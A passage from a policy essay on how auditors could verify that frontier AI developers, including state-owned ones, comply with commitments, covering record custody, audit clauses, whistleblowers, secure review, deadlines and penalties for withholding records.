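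The United States has already tried a reporting duty under an older law. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). The 2023 executive order apparently relied on this section to make companies report on their training, their test results and who owned and held their models' weights. The Commerce Department said in January 2024 that it had begun requiring reports, but published few details. A government that already has the legal authority can introduce such a duty quickly, but the next administration can remove it just as quickly. Ordinary legislation would take longer to pass but would probably last longer.

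Copies outside the owning state make it harder to alter records after an auditor asks for them. WADA could prove that someone had changed the Moscow laboratory's data because it had an earlier copy. An AI developer could send cryptographic fingerprints of its logs and checkpoints to a foreign custodian every week. The fingerprints would reveal almost nothing about the files and cost little to store. But they can't replace a file that the developer deletes or show that a log was accurate when it was written.

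The custodian should therefore hold full encrypted copies of scheduler logs and financing agreements. The developer can't be the only one with the key, or it could refuse to unlock them. An arbitrator could hold a second key and release it under agreed conditions. Model weights are too dangerous to copy so freely, so fingerprints and testing inside the developer's building are a better compromise. The developer should also get any export permission before it starts work, because the owning state has a reason to refuse once a dispute begins, as China did in the Nuctech case.

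### Binding owners and suppliers

The simplest way to give auditors access to the shareholder's second building is to require the developer to have the shareholder sign an audit access clause before using any machines there. Cloud providers and large customers could sign the same clause. The telecom company in the financing example would then have to disclose the reimbursement, but the treasury would not.

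A government can attach similar terms to its own funding. Bullock and colleagues think it reasonably likely that American agencies could use conditions on federal contracts, and perhaps grants, to oversee AI. A state that owns a developer and wants foreign customers to trust it could require audit access whenever it lends the developer money or computing power. The state would give up some secrecy but would not need a foreign court.

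If the owner is a state fund, it should waive its immunity when it signs. The waiver should name the fund, accept arbitration and the courts' support for that arbitration, and consent separately to injunctions and to the seizure of specified commercial property. The person signing needs authority to bind the fund, and the fund's promise may not bind the ministry above it. Because British law may still prevent a court from fining a state for withholding documents, the association could also ask the fund to deposit money with a bank outside the owning state. The contract could instruct the bank to pay out if the arbitrators find a breach, so nobody would have to seize state property. The waiver works best as a condition of entering a market, since a fund could otherwise decline to sign.

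### Employees and officials who know

People can point an auditor to records it doesn't know to request. Baker and colleagues list the employees likely to know about different violations. Engineers and cluster managers might know about undeclared work on a known cluster, and builders, maintenance workers, chip suppliers and procurement staff might know about a hidden data centre. In the financing example, someone in the telecom company's accounts department presumably recorded the reimbursement.

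Interviews work better when the auditor can compare the answers with another source. An engineer could check the part of the developer's declaration that covers the weeks they worked on a project, without seeing the rest. A criminal penalty for lying would make the answer more reliable if a court could enforce it where the witness is.

An employee who asks to see the auditor attracts attention. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a developer send many relevant employees on regular visits of equal length to a building that the auditor has secured, so that the employer wouldn't know who had reported anything. Financial rewards could also encourage reporting. Baker and colleagues say the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower awards totaled about $600 million in 2023, and that each award is worth 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. Paying only for claims that the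 auditor can confirm would discourage invented ones.

These measures need little new technology, a considerable advantage over chip receipts. But a government can weaken them by choosing loyal staff, dividing the work so that few people understand it, and threatening those who talk. A private contract can't protect an engineer in Riyadh or Hangzhou from prosecution under a secrecy law. A treaty could include a promise not to prosecute, but an engineer might reasonably doubt it. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a further incentive, though it would mean leaving home, and relatives who stayed behind might still be at risk.

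### Showing secrets to a small number of people

Secure review would let auditors check records without exposing military work or trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues compare it with company mergers, in which a separate "clean team" examines confidential files in a controlled environment and takes no part in commercial decisions. An auditor could inspect the complete scheduler log inside the developer's building and take away only the total chip-hours for each type of work. The log would need to include military jobs, because an auditor can't confirm a total that excludes part of the cluster.

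Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, consider similar arrangements for a developer's own auditors, including different levels of access for different people and limits on how long they can view sensitive information. Internal auditors could do much of the routine checking without showing outsiders the files. But they report to the board, and the state may have chosen the board of a company it owns, so foreign customers would still need someone independent to test the auditors' work.

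Technology might eventually let an auditor run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined and protected areas on Nvidia H100 chips, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

The owning state could use the selection of cleared auditors as another way to refuse access. Outsiders have little reason to trust the result if the owning state chooses the auditors, and the owner will suspect spying if a rival state does. The two sides could agree on a long list of candidates in advance, let the owner reject a limited number and have an independent body pick from the rest. Once the owner had used up its rejections, any further objection would count as a refusal of access.

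### Deadlines, penalties and unverified claims

A developer can produce an existing scheduler log in days, but may need weeks to get papers from a foreign bank. The contract or law should set a separate deadline for each kind of record and let an independent mediator extend it. A dispute over one document shouldn't delay the others. Short deadlines can encourage careless answers, so the developer should be able to correct an honest mistake without penalty if it does so promptly.

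Penalties should make withholding a record more expensive than disclosing it. Let V be the penalty for the underlying violation, N the penalty for withholding the record, and r the chance that the auditor proves the violation anyway. Disclosure costs the developer V, while withholding costs it N + rV on average, so withholding is cheaper when N is less than (1 − r)V. If V is $100 million and the auditor has a 30 percent chance of proving the violation without the record, N has to exceed $70 million. UEFA's penalties in Manchester City's case created an incentive to withhold records.

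An innocent developer might also refuse because it fears theft or prosecution at home. A tribunal should therefore offer secure review before imposing a heavy penalty. If the developer still refuses, the tribunal should move from a public warning to suspending the developer's certificate and, if a statute allows it, restricting sales. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make non-cooperation a violation in itself. The auditor would then need to prove only that the developer did not comply with a valid request, not what the missing record would have shown.

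If the penalties fail, the auditor should still publish what it couldn't verify. The report should identify the claim, the missing record, its holder and the date of the request. In the training example, the auditor might confirm the declared run and 41 million other chip-hours, but report that it couldn't verify the remaining 11.4 million because the developer hadn't supplied the logs. In the financing example, it might confirm that the telecom company paid $500 million but not that the company bore the cost.

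Such wording is fairer than an accusation, though customers may still treat it as one. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse or drop to a lower level when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A missed deadline could automatically do the same, so that a developer couldn't keep advertising last year's clean audit while arguing about this year's records.
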